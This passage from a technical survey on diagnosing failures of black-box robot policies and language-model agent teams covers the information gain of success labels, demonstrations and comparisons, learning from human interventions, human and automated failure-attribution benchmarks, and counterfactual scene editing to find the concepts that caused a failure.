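Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and the sum covers all the available options. With $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ they always choose the best option.

The system holds a belief $b(r)$, which is a probability for each reward the user might have. The expected information gain of a type of feedback is the average amount by which an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward:

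$$I = \mathbb{E}_{r,c}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(c\mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(c\mid r')\,b(r')}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of an answer from a user with reward $r$, and the denominator is the average probability of that answer over all the rewards under consideration. If every possible user would answer the same way, the ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. The rule is to ask for the feedback with the highest gain. Jeon and colleagues point out that the rule can easily account for drawbacks such as the time feedback takes the user.

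For example, four mugs hang on a rack and the robot has brought the blue one. The user wanted one particular mug, and the system considers all four equally likely. The label will be "yes" with probability 1/4, so its expected gain is

$$-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

In a demonstration, the user fetches the mug they wanted, which distinguishes all four possibilities and gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. This is more information than a label gives, but a demonstration takes 60 seconds and a label takes 2. The label gives about 0.41 bits per second and the demonstration about 0.03, so the label is about twelve times as efficient.

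If the answer is "no", the robot can bring another mug and the system can ask again. Identifying the right mug takes 2.25 labels on average, or 4.5 seconds of answering, but the user also has to watch an average of 1.25 new runs. If watching a run takes more than about 44 seconds, the demonstration is quicker overall. RAQ avoids this viewing time by showing the user a single image, which works when the outcome is visible in a photograph.

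Having more possible rewards can also favor demonstrations. With 64 equally likely rewards, a label that would be "yes" under only one of them gives 0.12 bits, or 0.06 bits per second. A demonstration that separates them all gives 6 bits, or 0.1 bits per second. A label gives at most one bit, which happens when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. So if the system can choose which outcome to show, it should look for one that would get a "yes" under about half of the remaining rewards. Six labels that each halve the remaining rewards would be enough to distinguish all 64.

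Mistakes reduce these gains. If the user with the four mugs presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the expected gain from the first label falls from 0.81 bits to 0.41.

A success label is sometimes useless, even if it takes almost no effort to give. Suppose a robot freezes in front of two mugs, one glass and one ceramic. The user will say that the run failed whichever mug they wanted, so the label doesn't show which one it was. A demonstration would show which mug they wanted, but not why the robot froze.

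Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in simulation, using eight 25-by-25 grids of coloured cells where a path's reward depended on the red, green and blue values of its cells. Simulated users answered ten questions about four of the grids, and the researchers measured how well the learned reward worked on the other four, averaging over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations taught the system a lot at first but soon added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually gave a more precise estimate. A system that could choose between them asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later, and got the benefits of both.

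The experiment supports the information-gain rule less strongly than it first appears to. The system chose questions by estimating how many candidate rewards would remain after the answer, instead of using the formula above. It used the average number remaining for demonstrations but the number remaining after the less helpful answer for comparisons, which biases the choice towards demonstrations. The simulated users never made mistakes, the experiment treated a demonstration as no more effort than a comparison, and the researchers didn't test success labels.

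Their result doesn't conflict with asking for a label first, as Peng and colleagues' system does. In the grids, it was already established that the system had to learn a reward from scratch. In diagnosis, there may have been no failure, and asking for a label is the easiest way to find out.

Information gain about the reward also doesn't measure how much a demonstration would help repair the policy. If the policy has never lifted a glass mug, a demonstration contains the actions it lacks, while a "no" gives it nothing to imitate. This can justify asking for a demonstration even when the system already knows what the user wants. But a demonstration shows only one acceptable way to do the task. In Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task, the book could go into any of several empty slots. A demonstration that used the left slot wouldn't show that the right one was also acceptable, but a "yes" to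 a picture of the book in the right slot would.

### When the true reason is missing from the list

The system can compute information gain only over the rewards it considers possible. If the user's real reward isn't among them, more answers can make things worse.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show this with 500 simulated users and a robot arm. Each user cared to a different degree about three features of the arm's movement: its distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. A learning method called DemPref received one demonstration and then the answers to ten comparisons. It modelled the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

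$$r_\theta(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ their weights. When DemPref knew all three features, it learned the task well. When Mehta and Losey removed one, its performance declined as it received more answers.

They explain that DemPref attributed the users' choices to the two features it still had. Suppose a user prefers one run to another because the arm stays away from the ball. If the arm also moves higher in that run, a robot that can't represent the distance from the ball will infer that the user likes height. Later answers can reinforce this inference, and Bayes' rule can't correct it, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability.

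The same thing could happen in diagnosis. If a robot fails because a mug is glass, but the system's list of concepts covers only colour, shape and position, the system will use every further answer to shift blame among those three. It can reduce this risk by reserving some probability for an unlisted cause, and by suspecting that the list is incomplete when no combination of its concepts explains the answers well.

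Another option is to do without a list of features. Mehta and Losey's method trains neural networks to predict the reward directly from the robot's state. It did worse than DemPref when DemPref was given all the features, and better when one was missing. But such a network doesn't identify which concept matters to the user, so it is more useful for repairing behaviour than for explaining a failure.

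### What the questions ask of people

*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) surveys the types of question that learning systems ask people. These include requests for labels, comparisons, demonstrations and rewritten outputs, as well as questions about whether a feature matters for the task, such as "Does it matter whether the mug is made of glass?"

Asking the user whether a concept matters is the most direct way to find out if it is task-relevant. The question takes only a few seconds to answer, and the answer gives a full bit of information if the system considered yes and no equally likely. But the system must already have a name for the concept and a reason to ask about it rather than dozens of others. Running the policy in edited scenes can supply that reason by showing which concepts affect the policy's behaviour. The user also has to know whether the concept matters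 to them. Someone who has never thought about whether the robot should bring glass mugs may find it easier to judge a picture of the robot bringing one.

Teaching the system a concept it lacks takes more work. Mehta and Losey compared their method with FERL, which learns missing features from the user. FERL needed ten demonstrations of each missing feature before it could start to learn the task.

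Demonstrations are also often poor. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) attributes this to robots being hard to control remotely and having many joints, and to people's limited attention and foresight. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who guides a robot arm by hand but can't reach the far side of the table. Every demonstration stops short of the goal, so giving more won't help. But the same person could easily say whether the robot reached the far side when it ran on its own.

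Comparisons require no physical skill, but Singh and colleagues note that they are often harder to answer than questions about success, especially early in training, when all the runs may be equally bad. A user who sees one robot drop the mug and another knock it over can label both runs as failures but may have no preference between them.

Mehta and Losey's study of 15 people found no significant difference in how easy participants found it to give feedback through demonstrations alone or through a mix of demonstrations and other feedback. Each participant taught a robot arm one task with four learning methods, giving six pieces of feedback to each. Two of the methods used six demonstrations, a third used two demonstrations and four comparisons, and the fourth used two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The study was small, and every method required at least two demonstrations,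 so it can't show how people would feel about giving only labels.

People may also judge a run relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to whether it did better or worse than expected. A person could then answer "yes" for a clumsy robot's run but "no" if a better robot did the same thing. A question such as "Is this result good enough to leave as it is?" might reduce this effect, because it asks about the finished task.

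### Robots that learn from both labels and interventions

Several robot systems from 2025 and 2026 collect both success labels and corrections, also called interventions. Physical Intelligence trained one of them, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes.

People label every run as a success or a failure, and the system converts the label into a reward for each step:

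$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A second model learns from many labelled runs to predict the total future reward, which for a run that will succeed is minus the number of steps left. The system uses these predictions to score individual actions. Suppose the robot is 100 steps from success, and ten steps later it is 80 steps away. It has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so its action scores +10. If it drops the shirt and is 120 steps away instead, the score is −30. The system marks actions with scores above a threshold as "positive" and the others as "negative". The policy trains on all of them, with the mark as part of its input, and then runs with the mark set to "positive".

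The system marks every action the human operator takes during an intervention as positive, whatever the predicted reward. Amin and colleagues use interventions to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They don't expect interventions to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over disrupts the run and even experts' interventions vary in quality. The labels provide the information for those improvements.

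One of their experiments shows how much can be achieved with labels alone. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from an arrangement in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs each, with no interventions or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had to tell the system why the policy had left the collar facing down. Labels were enough because the policy sometimes folded the shirt correctly, so there were good actions to reinforce, but they would not have been enough for a policy that never did.

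This approach would take a lot of time for someone at home. Answering 1,200 questions at two seconds each takes 40 minutes, and the robot would need about 67 hours if every run lasted the full 200 seconds allowed. Diagnosing the cause of the failure could save much of that time.

The labels can also help show when a failure happened. In the examples from Amin and colleagues, the predicted reward drops at the moments when the robot makes a mistake, even though people labelled only whole runs. The drop identifies the step where the mistake happened, but not the concept that caused it.

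The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar system called Learning While Deploying, which pooled runs, final success labels and human corrections from sixteen two-armed robots. With a four-hour training budget (about 60 robot-hours), it scored an average of 0.95 across eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only to imitate good examples. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the corrections. The survey also recommends diagnosing a failure before choosing how to update the policy, because a wrong reward needs to be corrected and a missing behaviour needs more examples.

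Amin and colleagues acknowledge that marking every intervention as positive is reasonable only if the operators always act well. But *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed real interventions and found that people's corrections are suboptimal and can diverge from what the robot's policy is learning. Its method therefore lets interventions guide the robot strongly at first, then relies more on the task reward as people intervene less often. A difference between the policy's action and the user's isn't always a mistake by the policy, and a label on the finished run can help to tell whether the difference mattered.

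Success labels can help even when nobody can retrain the policy. The method in *Back on Track* (2026) suits a black-box policy well because it leaves the original policy unchanged, and the only information it needs about the task is whether each run succeeded. From the recorded runs, it builds a monitor that detects when the policy is in trouble and a fallback policy that briefly takes over before returning control.

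With π\*0.6, operators decide when to intervene, whereas *AutoIntervene* (2026) automates the switching between policy and operator. It returns control to the policy once the robot is back in a situation that its training data covers. Two rounds of *AutoIntervene* raised average success across seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points. It also achieved a higher average than recording additional complete demonstrations, with about 74% less recorded control time.

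*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the robot's uncertainty to decide whether to act, ask the user a question or request an intervention. The paper compares this with two older approaches. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot constantly and intervenes whenever it departs from what the person wants. In EnsembleDAgger, several versions of the policy run side by side, and the robot asks for help when they disagree. EnsembleDAgger saves the user from watching, but like a runtime monitor it can miss a reward shift, because all the versions may agree on the wrong object.

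## How well can people find the cause by watching or reading a failed run?

Users can give a success label or a demonstration without explaining the failure. Asking them why the run failed could be quicker if their answers were reliable, but in a pilot study by Peng and colleagues, users failed to name the concepts that mattered. Studies of robots and language-model agents show more about what people can work out from a recording.

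### Watching a robot fail

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested people with no special knowledge of robots. Participants watched a simulated Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, try to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot followed a plan made up of separate actions, such as driving to the table, detecting the object and grasping it, and it stopped when one of them failed. The researchers created 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes:

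- the object was too far away for the arm,
- it was too close to other objects,
- it wasn't where the robot was looking,
- something hid it from view,
- the robot had lost track of its own position,
- its motors were malfunctioning.

Each participant first saw three successful runs and then six failures, one for each cause, with no explanation. For each failure, they named the cause and suggested a remedy. They then did the same for twelve more failures under one of five conditions. When the object was hidden, for example, participants received the following information:

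| Condition | What the participant learned |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the object because the object was hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the objects around it but couldn't find the right one |
| Failed action, context and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the right object, because that object was hidden from view |

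Some people can find the cause just by watching, at least when the failures are as simple as those in Das and colleagues' study. The researchers recruited 80 people online, and 10 of them got everything right on the first six failures. The researchers assumed these 10 weren't novices and excluded them, which left 13 to 15 people in each condition.

The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved from the first six failures to the last twelve, so the results are gains in F1, not percentages of correct answers. A person's F1 score for a cause combines the share of its cases they recognised with how often they were right when they named it.

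People were better at naming the cause when explanations included context than when they received no explanation (p = 0.001) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had the same effect. People who received context also improved more at choosing the remedy than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations with history were more helpful than no explanation for both the cause (p = 0.003) and the remedy (p = 0.006). Combining context and history worked best overall. It helped with failures that were visible in the scene, and especially with internal ones, such as a motor fault, that participants couldn't see.

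Context probably helps because a failed action usually has several possible causes. If the robot can't detect a carton of milk, the carton may be behind something or may not be there. The user should clear the view in the first case and fetch the milk in the second. History also narrows the search by showing which parts of the plan worked. A user who knows that the robot finished scanning the table has less reason to suspect that it got lost on the way there.

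The evidence that history helps is weaker than the evidence that context helps. The significant differences are between explanations that include history and no explanation, so they don't show that history adds anything once people have the context. Groups of 13 to 15 people are too small to settle this.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), a smaller study by the same researchers, tested whether people could identify the failed action and whether they could choose the right remedy. Its 45 participants became better at identifying the failed action, and more confident about it, when the explanation named that action. Those who also received context chose the right remedy significantly more often, so a user can be confident about which action failed and still choose the wrong fix.

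The researchers could write these explanations correctly because they had created the failures and already knew the causes. In a second experiment in 2021, they trained a neural network to write the explanations. It produced exactly the right wording in about 82% of cases in an office it hadn't seen in training. People who read explanations from the best version of the network did about as well as those who read the scripted ones, although these groups were also small. But the network had learned from failures with known causes, and its inputs included the status of every action and the robot's distance from the object.

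Das and colleagues' participants could make good use of a diagnosis, but a black-box policy doesn't supply one, so its user has to get it another way. The policy may turn camera images directly into arm movements, with no separate detection step that can report an error. It may not even stop when it fails. For example, a robot may carry out every movement correctly but bring an apple to someone who wanted an orange.

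### Which step was decisive?

A language-model agent's transcript gives people more evidence than a video of a robot, because it includes the agent's plans, tool calls and messages to other agents. It can still be hard to find the step where the run went wrong when the transcript has over a hundred steps and the first mistake looked reasonable at the time.

Zhang and colleagues, who blame the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, also give a formula for it. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ and any later errors corrected. The decisive error step is

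$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and }\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The transcript records $\tau$ but not $\tau^{(t)}$, so anyone who reads it to pick the step that caused the failure is predicting how a different run would have ended.

Suppose someone asks a team of agents what museum tickets will cost for two adults and a child:

1. A planner assigns the work. A search agent will find the prices, a calculator will add them up, and a checker will compare the prices with the museum's current website.
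2. The search agent opens last year's price list and reports €18 per adult and €9 per child.
3. The calculator arrives at €45.
4. The checker confirms the addition but doesn't open the website.
5. The planner gives the user a total of €45. Tickets now cost €20 and €10, so the right answer is €50.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have given the right answer, so both errors are decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition selects step 2 because it came first.

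Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, so they would select step 4. The team could still have succeeded after step 2, because the checker's job was to catch a wrong price. Failure became inevitable when the checker approved the total at step 4.

Under their formal definition, failure is inevitable when every feasible continuation of the run fails. If "feasible" covered anything an agent could conceivably do, the blame would often shift to the end of the run. In the museum example, the planner could have looked up the prices itself at step 5. Annotators therefore have to judge which agent was responsible for catching the mistake, and that depends on what the system's designer wanted each agent to do.

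*DeFA* (2026) uses another rule. For each suspect step, a language model assesses whether a correct action was feasible and would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each explains the failure and how much evidence supports it. In one example, errors at steps 12, 16 and 19 form a chain, and DeFA selects step 16, which matches the benchmark's label.

These differences affect which agent gets repaired. Someone who blames step 2 will improve the search agent, while someone who blames step 4 will improve the checker. A better checker might also catch other agents' mistakes, but a better search agent would prevent this one.

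### How far experts agree

TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience developing and debugging such systems, identified the responsible agent and the decisive step. Before they discussed uncertain cases, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

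Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if random labels would disagree 90% of the time, an alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed about 32% of the time. A common rule of thumb, from Krippendorff, is that alpha should be at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The step labels fall just short of the lower threshold.

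It is also unclear how many runs these figures cover. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among the annotators in the first round, but alpha can only be calculated from runs that more than one person annotated.

Agreement was much lower in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where three experts independently judged every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and just one flagged 56.1%. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since the experts had between five and more than ten years of experience in AI.

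The instructions may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks. TraceElephant's annotators looked for one step under a shared definition. The experts in the other study could flag as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on the right strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so they would flag different steps even if they agreed about everything that happened.

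To build the training data for *ReCast*, researchers had three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) each pick the root cause of 1,496 failures. All the usable answers agreed in 766 cases (51%), and two of the three models agreed in another 346 (23%). People reviewed the remaining 384 (26%). Agreement doesn't prove the models are right, since all three may mistake the same conspicuous error for the root cause. The models only read the transcripts, and nobody tested whether correcting the chosen step would have saved the run.

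Reading transcripts also takes people a long time. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours in total on 184 failed runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. A user who can mark whether a run succeeded in two seconds is unlikely to spend half an hour looking for the cause of a failure.

### How accurate is automated attribution?

Those 184 runs make up Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that covers 127 systems of cooperating agents. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the decisive step. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The highest accuracy any method reached was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step. Guessing the step at random would have been right about 19% of the time on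 the shorter logs and 4% on the longer ones. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods were close to 0%.

The prompt accounted for some of the poor performance. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added reminders of the guidance that the human annotators had followed. With these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer logs rose from 6% to 24% when it was given the whole log at once and the right answer to the original task.

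Two papers from October 2026 report better results, one with a method called ReCast and the other, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), with a method called SOAP. Both methods have a separate open-weight model read the transcript and use that model's internal activations to score each step, so they don't need access to the internals of the agent that failed. ReCast learns from runs with labelled root causes, while SOAP builds its reference data from failed runs without step labels, although it uses a small labelled set to choose its settings.

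The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method's first choice matched the labelled step. The language-model column shows the best result among Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna when they read one step at a time.

| Test set | Random step | Language model | ReCast | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 16.4 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 5.8 | 21.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
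| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6 | 29.4 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9 | 18.9 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.5 | 54.4 | 84.1 | – |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 | – |

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of each set, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

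The much higher scores on Who&When Pro have several possible explanations. The benchmark takes successful runs, inserts an error and keeps the altered run only if it then fails. Its labels therefore record the result of an experiment, whereas most labels in the first four rows are experts' opinions. But its runs are also short, averaging six steps, and ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot, because everything before the error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first obvious mistake is usually the right answer. In natural failures, harmless mistakes can come first. AFTraj-2K contains both inserted errors and natural failures.

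In natural failures, the consequences of a mistake can be easier to notice than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent many later steps trying to recover. A reader searching for the worst-looking step will probably pick one of the failed recoveries. Chen and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last.

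SOAP tries to correct for this by passing suspicion back to earlier steps. Each step $i$ starts with its own suspicion score $S_i$. The method then adds a share of $A_i$, a weighted average of the later steps' scores:

$$S_i^{\text{final}} = S_i + \gamma A_i.$$

The average $A_i$ gives more weight to later steps that relied heavily on step $i$. SOAP estimates this reliance from how much attention the reading model gives step $i$ when it processes the later step. The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much $A_i$ counts. A wrong click that looked harmless can then move up the ranking because a series of suspicious steps depended on it.

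### Outputs alone or the full trace

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was given, such as its own instructions and the exact history it could see. If an agent ignores a deadline, the reader can't tell whether it overlooked the deadline or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's cases.

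TraceElephant records this missing information, so the researchers could measure how much it helps. They gave GPT-4o either the complete trace or only the outputs, and also told it the right answer to the task or whether the software tests had passed. The better of two set-ups let the model look up individual steps in the trace.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
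| Without the system's description and configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces helped more with finding the step that caused the failure than with finding the agent responsible. This makes sense because the outputs often show what each agent was doing, but whether an action was a mistake depends on what the agent knew at the time. The annotators had also seen the full traces, so some of their labels may rely on information that isn't in the outputs.

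A full trace contains the messages and tool results that pass between the parts of the system, but no weights or activations, so a developer can record one even if the underlying language model is a black box. Someone who uses a finished agent through a website often can't, so their situation is closer to the last row of the table.

Chen and colleagues also let the method re-run the agents. It chose up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked whether the problem disappeared over the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small because each test stopped after three steps. They set that limit because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and correcting one step might not have made the run succeed.

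Results also vary between teams that use the same data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole trace at once, without the right answer to the task, it found the step in 23% of Magentic-One runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reported 6% for the same model and reading method on half of those runs. Differences in the prompt or in how much of the trace the model received could explain the gap, so a published accuracy figure may not carry over to a user's own agents.

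### What a label means when annotators disagree

In the museum example, a model that names step 4 would get no credit if the label were step 2, even though correcting either step would have saved the run. Low accuracy can therefore result from problems with the labels as well as with the model.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, it was unclear which of two agents to blame. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

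GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 runs with certain labels but only 7% of the 14 with uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. This suggests that unreliable labels make the models look less accurate than they are, but the uncertain runs may also be harder. The reviewers had begun to suspect the labels after comparing them with the models' answers, which could have influenced which labels they called uncertain.

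One solution is to keep the disagreement in the data by ranking steps according to the share of experts who flagged them, as In and colleagues do, rather than choosing one step. They compare a model's ranking with the experts' using nDCG, a score that rewards putting the most widely flagged steps near the top and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. On the longer runs of a hand-built team, it scored 0.44, and a random ranking scored 0.13.

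The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated how well models attribute failures because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. The results partly support this. The models did far better than chance, but their nDCG of 0.44 is well below the maximum of 1, and it can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for single steps. Combining models from different companies raised the score on the longer runs to about 0.50, which suggests that different models detect different problems.

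A ranking is also more useful to someone who has to check the answer. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first only 36% of the time, but placed it in the top five 78% of the time. Reading five steps takes much less time than reading the whole transcript. Attribution can also be useful across many runs even when it is often wrong about individual ones. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system.

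How two people can resolve a disagreement depends on what they disagree about. If it is whether last year's price list was out of date, they can look at the museum's website. If it is whether the checker should have opened that website, they need to know what the designer or user expected of the checker. Rereading the transcript won't tell them that unless someone wrote the expectation down.

When people disagree about whether a correction would have saved the run, they can try the correction. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, divides a failed run into attempts and identifies a possible mistake in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and lets the agents continue. This turned 28% of failed runs into successes on one set of general-assistant tasks and 18% on a set of web tasks. Sometimes several different edits could each repair the same run, so annotators had no single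 correct answer to find in those runs.

A successful edit is good evidence that the run could have been saved at that point, but it doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake. The new instruction may have contained a hint that the agent couldn't reasonably have been expected to think of. The agents might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit, so a fair test should re-run the unedited version several times. A failed edit can also be misleading. If a browsing agent can't search within a page, a better instruction to find a word on that page may not help, even if the original instruction was wrong.

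## How does a counterfactual demonstration find the cause?

A single failed run could have many causes. The user could rule out most of them by also seeing the robot succeed in a scene that differed in only one respect. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), the method of Peng and colleagues, creates that comparison. The robot can't succeed in the scene where it has just failed, so the system gets the right behaviour from the user and then searches for an edited scene in which the policy produces that behaviour on its own.

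### From a crash to a repaired policy

DFA starts from a list of concepts for each object in the scene, such as its presence, colour and material. It also needs an editor that can change any item on the list and produce the image the policy would then receive. With the glass mug, the method works as follows:

1. **Run.** The policy tries to fetch the glass mug, and the robot crashes.
2. **Success label.** The system asks whether this was what the user wanted. The user says no.
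3. **Demonstration.** The user shows the robot how to fetch the mug, and the system records the actions.
4. **Search.** The system edits the starting scene, runs the policy in each edited version and compares its actions with the user's. With a ceramic mug in the same place, they match.
5. **Feedback.** The system shows the user the failed run and the successful one, and asks whether the mug's material should matter. This user says no.
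6. **Copies.** The system uses data augmentation to make copies of the user's demonstration with a ceramic mug, a steel one and so on.
7. **Fine-tuning.** The policy trains to imitate the demonstration and its copies. The system then runs it again, and repeats the procedure if the user still reports a failure.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem. Let $\Phi(s)_i^j$ be the value of concept $j$ for object $i$ in scene $s$. The original starting scene is $s_0'$, and a set of edits $\Delta\phi$ turns it into $s_0^{\text{cf}}$. The system looks for

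$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\Phi(s_0')_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^h| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

The sum counts the concepts that changed. The constraint requires the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$, to stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the user's action $a_t^h$ at every step. Of the edits that meet this constraint, the system chooses one that changes the fewest concepts.

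Suppose the search gives these results:

| Edit | Concepts changed | What the policy does | Matches the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue table | 1 | Crashes | No |
| Round table | 1 | Crashes | No |
| Ceramic mug | 1 | Fetches the mug | Yes |
| Ceramic mug and blue table | 2 | Fetches the mug | Yes |

The system chooses the ceramic mug on its own. Without the preference for small edits, it could replace the whole living room with a room from the factory. The policy would probably succeed there, but the user wouldn't learn why it failed at home.

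The user's answer in step 5 determines what the policy learns. If the user considers the glass object a cup and says the material matters, the system makes no copies and trains the policy on the single demonstration. It does the same if it finds no matching edit.

The copies save the user time. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng says in MIT EECS's account of the work. If neither the shape nor the colour of an object matters, and the list has 29 shapes and 81 colours, one demonstration can provide 2,349 versions.

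However, the copies are correct only if the same actions work in all of them, and a user's indifference to a feature doesn't guarantee that. A user may not care whether a mug is tall or short, but the gripper has to close at a different height for each. Peng and colleagues' mug example avoids this problem because the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones. Changing the colour rarely causes the problem either. When the shape changes, or the new material needs a gentler grip, the system should check that the copied actions still work before it trains on the copies.

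### The cost of trying every edit

Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively, and the number of edits grows quickly. The largest of their three test environments, VIMA, is a simulated tabletop where an arm moves objects. It has up to four objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours. Each object could have 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, so there are $4 \times (28 + 80) = 432$ ways to change one property. To change two, the system can pick two shapes, two colours, or one of each:

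$$6\cdot 28^2 + 6\cdot 80^2 + 16\cdot 28\cdot 80 = 78{,}944.$$

There are 6 pairs of objects, and both shapes or both colours in a pair could change. There are also 16 ways to combine one object's shape with one object's colour. Changing three properties gives about 7.9 million possibilities.

Every edit needs its own rollout. On a real robot, at 30 seconds per run, the single edits would take 3.6 hours and the double edits about 27 days. Someone would also have to find a mug in every colour. The system can stop after the single edits if one of them works. But if the mug and the table both have colours the policy can't handle, it has to try the double edits.

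Peng and colleagues made the search easier by giving the system privileged information about the order of the objects. They also tested first whether an object's presence affected the policy. Removing a distractor takes one rollout and can rule out all 108 changes to its shape and colour. The test is less useful for the mug, because removing it will change the robot's behaviour whatever the mug is made of.

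They propose two further improvements. The system could learn from earlier tasks which concepts tend to cause failures, and try those first. It could also treat edits as continuous quantities and use gradient descent to find the best one. But with a black-box policy, it would have to estimate the gradients from many more rollouts or from a second model fitted to the policy's behaviour.

### What the user studies tested

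In the pilot study, five people saw VIMA tasks without counterfactuals and selected the concepts they thought were task-relevant. None did better than chance. Two selected too many concepts. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, only the two shapes mattered, but they added the colours because they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, because they could see that the goal was a pan and didn't imagine it could be anything else.

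These mistakes are about what the task requires, not about what made the policy fail, so the pilot mainly shows that people find abstract questions about relevance hard to answer. A concrete example can help by showing them what could vary.

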